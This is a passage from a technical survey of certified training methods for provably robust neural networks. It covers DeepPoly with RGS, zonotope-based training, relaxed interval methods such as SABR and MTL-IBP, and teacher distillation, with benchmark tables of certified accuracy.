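RGS only doubles the computation, but the DeepPoly bound itself takes too long to compute on the seven-layer network that most of the recent work on certified training uses. The next table gives Balauca and colleagues' certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

| Network | Weights | Intervals | MTL-IBP | DeepPoly with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
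| Five layers | 281,000 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 54.91% |
| Five layers, wider | 1.25 million | – | 56.36% | 59.34% |
| Seven layers | 17.2 million | 55.99% | 63.24% | too costly |

On the five-layer networks, DeepPoly with RGS beat MTL-IBP by 1.1 and 3.0 points. Moving from the smaller of these networks to the seven-layer one raised MTL-IBP's result by 9.4 points. Intervals are therefore the better choice when there is enough computation to train the seven-layer network with them but not with DeepPoly. The computation DeepPoly needs would remain an obstacle even if smoothing made its loss easy to optimise.

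Tight bounds compare better with interval bounds when the finished network has to be small. DeepPoly with RGS came within about a point of the seven-layer interval-trained network with a sixtieth of the weights. Balauca and colleagues suggest that networks for aircraft control and implanted medical devices are small enough for compute-heavy training.

### Penalising the size of a zonotope

Koller and colleagues use zonotopes in training without computing a worst-case loss from them. Their set-based training encloses the network's outputs in a zonotope with centre c and coefficient matrix G, then minimises

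(1 - τ) · (ordinary loss at c) + (τ/ε) · (1/n) · √(sum of the squared entries of G),

where n is the number of outputs and τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the zonotope's size counts. For the pair (x7, x8) in the small network, the squared coefficients add up to 3, so the size is √3/2, or about 0.87.

The gradient of the zonotope's size with respect to each coefficient is proportional to that coefficient, so training shrinks the longest parts fastest. Koller and colleagues call the result a gradient set, because every point in the zonotope has its own gradient, and gradient descent moves that point towards the centre. By contrast, a worst-case loss gives a gradient for only one combination of scores.

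One weakness is that the penalty also counts variation that doesn't change the network's answer. If every class score rises by the same amount, the zonotope is larger but the margins stay the same.

Zonotope training can take up to n times as much computation as ordinary training, where n is the number of noise symbols. Koller and colleagues accept the extra computation because they aim to produce networks that a verifier can check with a single zonotope pass. Checking 10,000 MNIST images this way on a six-layer convolutional network took about 30 minutes, whereas branch and bound can take more than a day.

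With this single pass, set-based training certified 95.89% of MNIST images at ε = 0.1 and 37.79% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, both about a percentage point or less above interval training. Its accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images was much higher than interval training's, 63.87% against 46.54%. On SVHN at ε = 0.01, it certified fewer images than interval training, 39.60% against 46.93%. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it certified almost no images at ε = 1/255.

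These results probably make set-based training look better than it is, because zonotopes are a poor verifier for interval-trained networks, as Jovanović and colleagues found. Koller and colleagues also averaged only the best three of five runs. A comparison within their own method, using the same loss on MNIST, is more informative. Zonotopes gave 96.13% and intervals 95.35%.

Zonotopes suit problems with few inputs. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the approach to simultaneously train and verify networks that serve as safety proofs for physical systems.

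### Making interval bounds less strict

The most successful methods still use interval bounds, whose loss takes little compute and is easy to optimise. They make the bounds tighter by no longer guaranteeing that they hold during training.

SABR (2023) uses an attack to find an input with a high loss, then computes interval bounds on a small box around it instead of on the full region. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) writes the loss as the largest interval loss over all boxes of radius τ that fit inside the full region of radius ε. In practice, the attack only approximates this maximum. In the small network, interval bounds on the full region give x7 an upper bound of 4. If the attack leads to a box of radius 0.2 around x1 = 0.8, x2 = 0, the bound on that box is 2.4, much closer to the true maximum of 2.

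TAPS (2023) splits the network in two. It passes intervals through the first part and then runs an attack inside the resulting box to find the worst input for the second part. This resembles COLT with a box instead of a zonotope, except that TAPS trains both parts together. Intervals overestimate the range in the first part, the attack can underestimate the loss in the second, and the two errors partly offset each other. A variant called STAPS starts from a small box, as SABR does.

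MTL-IBP (2024) simply mixes two losses:

(1 - α) · (loss at the attack's input) + α · (interval loss).

This is adversarial training at α = 0 and interval training at α = 1. CC-IBP, from the same researchers, mixes the margins before computing the loss. They call a loss expressive if it covers this whole range, and they found that being able to choose a point within the range was crucial for good results.

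None of these losses is a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss. If SABR's attack stops at x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0 in the small network, a box of radius 0.2 gives an upper bound of 1.8 on x7, although other permitted inputs reach 2. MTL-IBP can also underestimate the worst-case loss, which is 0.31 in this network. Interval bounds without the merged last layer give a loss of 1.31. If the attack finds only an input with a margin of 2, where the loss is 0.13, mixing the two losses with α = 0.01 gives 0.14.

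A low training loss therefore proves nothing about the network, but certified accuracy does not rely on that loss. After training, a sound verifier bounds the trained network's margins over the full region. Its proofs are valid however the weights were trained, though an unsound training loss may leave fewer images for which a proof exists or is easy to find.

Networks trained with these methods are harder to verify. In Koller and colleagues' single-pass test on SVHN, the SABR-trained network had a certified accuracy of only 12.62%, although 63.26% of images withstood an attack. Published results for these methods usually rely on branch and bound with time limits of around ten minutes or more per image. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks for one benchmark. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced this to 208 hours without changing which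 settings performed best.

Interval losses take little computation, so researchers can easily combine them with other training goals. Xu and Singh average the SABR loss over a network and compressed copies of it, so that the network stays verifiable after compression. When compression rounds the weights, they instead train against the worst small change to the weights, because rounding has no useful gradient. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* trains small recurrent text models on an interval certificate that holds however many times an altered passage repeats before the document. One type of model kept over 80% accuracy on unmodified text in every run, while Mamba, a better-known design, fell below 78% in two of three runs.

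### Learning from a robust teacher

The best results of 2026 for ReLU networks come from adding distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same architecture that is more accurate than the student but almost impossible to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, one CIFAR-10 teacher had a certified accuracy of 1.2% on 500 test images, and its student reached 64.4%.

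That paper's method, CC-Dist, adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that penalizes differences between the student's and the teacher's activations just before the last layer. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, averaged over six runs, and accuracy on unmodified images from 79.83% to 81.59%. At 8/255, it improved accuracy on unmodified images by about one percentage point but left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

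AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, uses the teacher's class probabilities instead. It replaces the adversarial term in MTL-IBP's loss with a penalty that is smallest when the student gives an attacked image the same probabilities as the teacher gives the original. This penalty sets a finite target for the margin between two classes' logits, whereas the ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the target margin is ln 9, or about 2.2.

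The AD-CERT paper compares the main methods on the seven-layer network. Each cell gives certified accuracy, with accuracy on unmodified images in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 55.99% (67.49%) | 35.28% (48.51%) | 19.82% (26.77%) |
| SABR | 63.61% (77.86%) | 35.34% (52.71%) | 20.96% (30.58%) |
| TAPS or STAPS | 64.21% (77.05%) | 35.25% (49.96%) | 22.31% (30.63%) |
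| MTL-IBP | 64.41% (78.82%) | 35.41% (54.28%) | 27.73% (35.97%) |
| CC-Dist | 64.60% (81.55%) | 35.52% (55.13%) | 27.88% (43.78%) |
| AD-CERT | 65.08% (79.21%) | 35.84% (53.69%) | 28.19% (40.06%) |

At small perturbations, the newer methods have much higher certified accuracy than plain intervals, but at 8/255 all six methods are within 0.6 points of one another. SortNet, a different kind of network whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change, does much better at 8/255, with a certified accuracy of 40.39%.

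Differences of less than a point between the newer methods mean little. Balauca and colleagues report 63.24% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 64.41% accuracy under attack, so the sources differ by more than AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist. When the AD-CERT researchers retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, it reached only 59.80%, almost five points below the average in the CC-Dist paper.

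### How equal tuning changes the ranking

Kaulen and colleagues did 300 training runs per benchmark for each of four methods: interval-bound training, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. They compared each method's best trade-offs between certified accuracy and accuracy on unmodified images, rather than one chosen setting per method. No method was best in every case. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, SABR was best for high accuracy on unmodified images, and MTL-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy.

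At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods gave some of the best trade-offs between certified accuracy and accuracy on unmodified images. Plain intervals and CROWN-IBP had the highest certified accuracy among networks with high accuracy on unmodified images, while SABR and MTL-IBP did best when certified accuracy mattered more. Poor tuning had hurt the older methods most. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's accuracy on unmodified images rose nearly six points over the best published results. Much of the gain came from restoring the gradual shift from ordinary to certified loss, which later work had dropped.

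Even these results are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is usual in the field. When they chose settings on separate images for CIFAR-10, every method's trade-offs became worse. Their study also covers only interval-based losses, so it doesn't show how DeepPoly with smoothing would rank after the same amount of tuning.
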